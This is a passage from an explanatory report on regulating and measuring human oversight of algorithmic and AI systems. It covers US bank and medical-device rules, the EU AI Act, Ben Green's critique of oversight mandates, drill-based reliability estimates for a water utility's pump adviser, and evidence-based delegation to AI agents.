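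The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that text on April 17, 2026. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, it sets no enforceable standards. American Banker quotes its statement that generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance". A blog post, *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), says it also excludes deterministic rule-based processes. If that is correct, the guidance covers narrow learning systems but not classic expert systems or language models that act on a bank's behalf.

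US rules on medical devices focus on what the maker changes. A company that sells a cleared device needs a new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. A 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes in advance, so a company can retrain a model under an agreed procedure without applying again each time.

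If a hospital's patients change and the software stays the same, neither condition for a new clearance applies. The FDA depends instead on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Those may reveal a sudden failure, but a model that ranks patients slightly worse every year may never cause an event that anyone traces to it. A doctor can also lawfully use a cleared device for a purpose the maker never proposed, so a hospital's use of the device can change without requiring a new clearance.

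| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Changed problem | Breached envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028 | Partly: new high-risk uses, but not a purpose that has lost its value | Yes, if it endangers health, safety or rights |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 by guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI | Yes, including uses beyond the original scope | Yes |
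| US medical device rules | In force | Only if the maker changes the intended use | Partly, through reports of harm and malfunctions |

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what such policies require, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and find it hard to tell the two apart.

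His second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a person will catch the mistakes may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable or unfair. When the system then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching it. Suppose the pump adviser's contract requires the dispatcher to verify every answer. In the drought she would be responsible for each wrong part, although nobody had given her the reservoir levels or the authority to suspend the adviser.

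Green would move the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments with pilots, planners and consultants support his first objection when one person checks one answer at a time. The objection applies less to a committee that sees many cases together and can stop the service, as Waymo's did in May. His second objection is harder to test, because that requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if no human overseer had been available. But it identifies a weakness in Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent and have authority but doesn't require evidence that they catch problems.

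### Measuring oversight

Recent proposals accept much of this and try to make oversight testable. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar, consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. By that standard, a dispatcher whose overrides raise the winter error rate from 6 to 11.8 percent is not providing effective oversight, however conscientious she is.

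Human oversight can aim for three levels, each harder to reach than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In error detection, the person also recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, or complementarity, the person and the system together do better than either alone. An organisation that needs only a handover shouldn't have to prove synergy, but it should be able to show that the handover works.

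The water company could measure this with drills. Once or twice a year it could feed a false reservoir reading into a practice copy of the system and time what happens. The chance that the whole sequence works is a product in which each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose someone notices the problem 80 percent of the time, the doubt reaches a person with authority 90 percent of the time, that person acts in time 70 percent of the time, and the fallback copes 80 percent of the time. Then

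0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.40

Training that raised the first figure to 95 percent would bring the total to 48 percent. Letting the duty engineer, acting alone, suspend the adviser might raise the third figure to 95 percent, which would bring the total to 55 percent and probably cost less than the training.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a rule called justified delegation for AI agents that act on the world. An organisation should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that people or software can detect its failures, recover from them safely and keep its authority within limits. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. In the research they reviewed, evidence that agents could take more kinds of action was stronger than evidence of recovery or independent checking. The rule is meant to guide judgement, not to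 give a score, so an organisation still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

A successful drill doesn't show that checks will hold up in a larger emergency. Waymo's confirmation checks had coped with smaller power cuts, but that record was a poor guide to one that darkened a third of a city. Likewise, a drill with one low reservoir would reveal little about a drought that empties them all. The water company could calculate the load for the larger event from the number of pumps and fitters. Outsiders need similar figures to judge a company's oversight for themselves. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the San Francisco hearing to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, so the city couldn't work out how long a car would wait for an answer in the next power cut.
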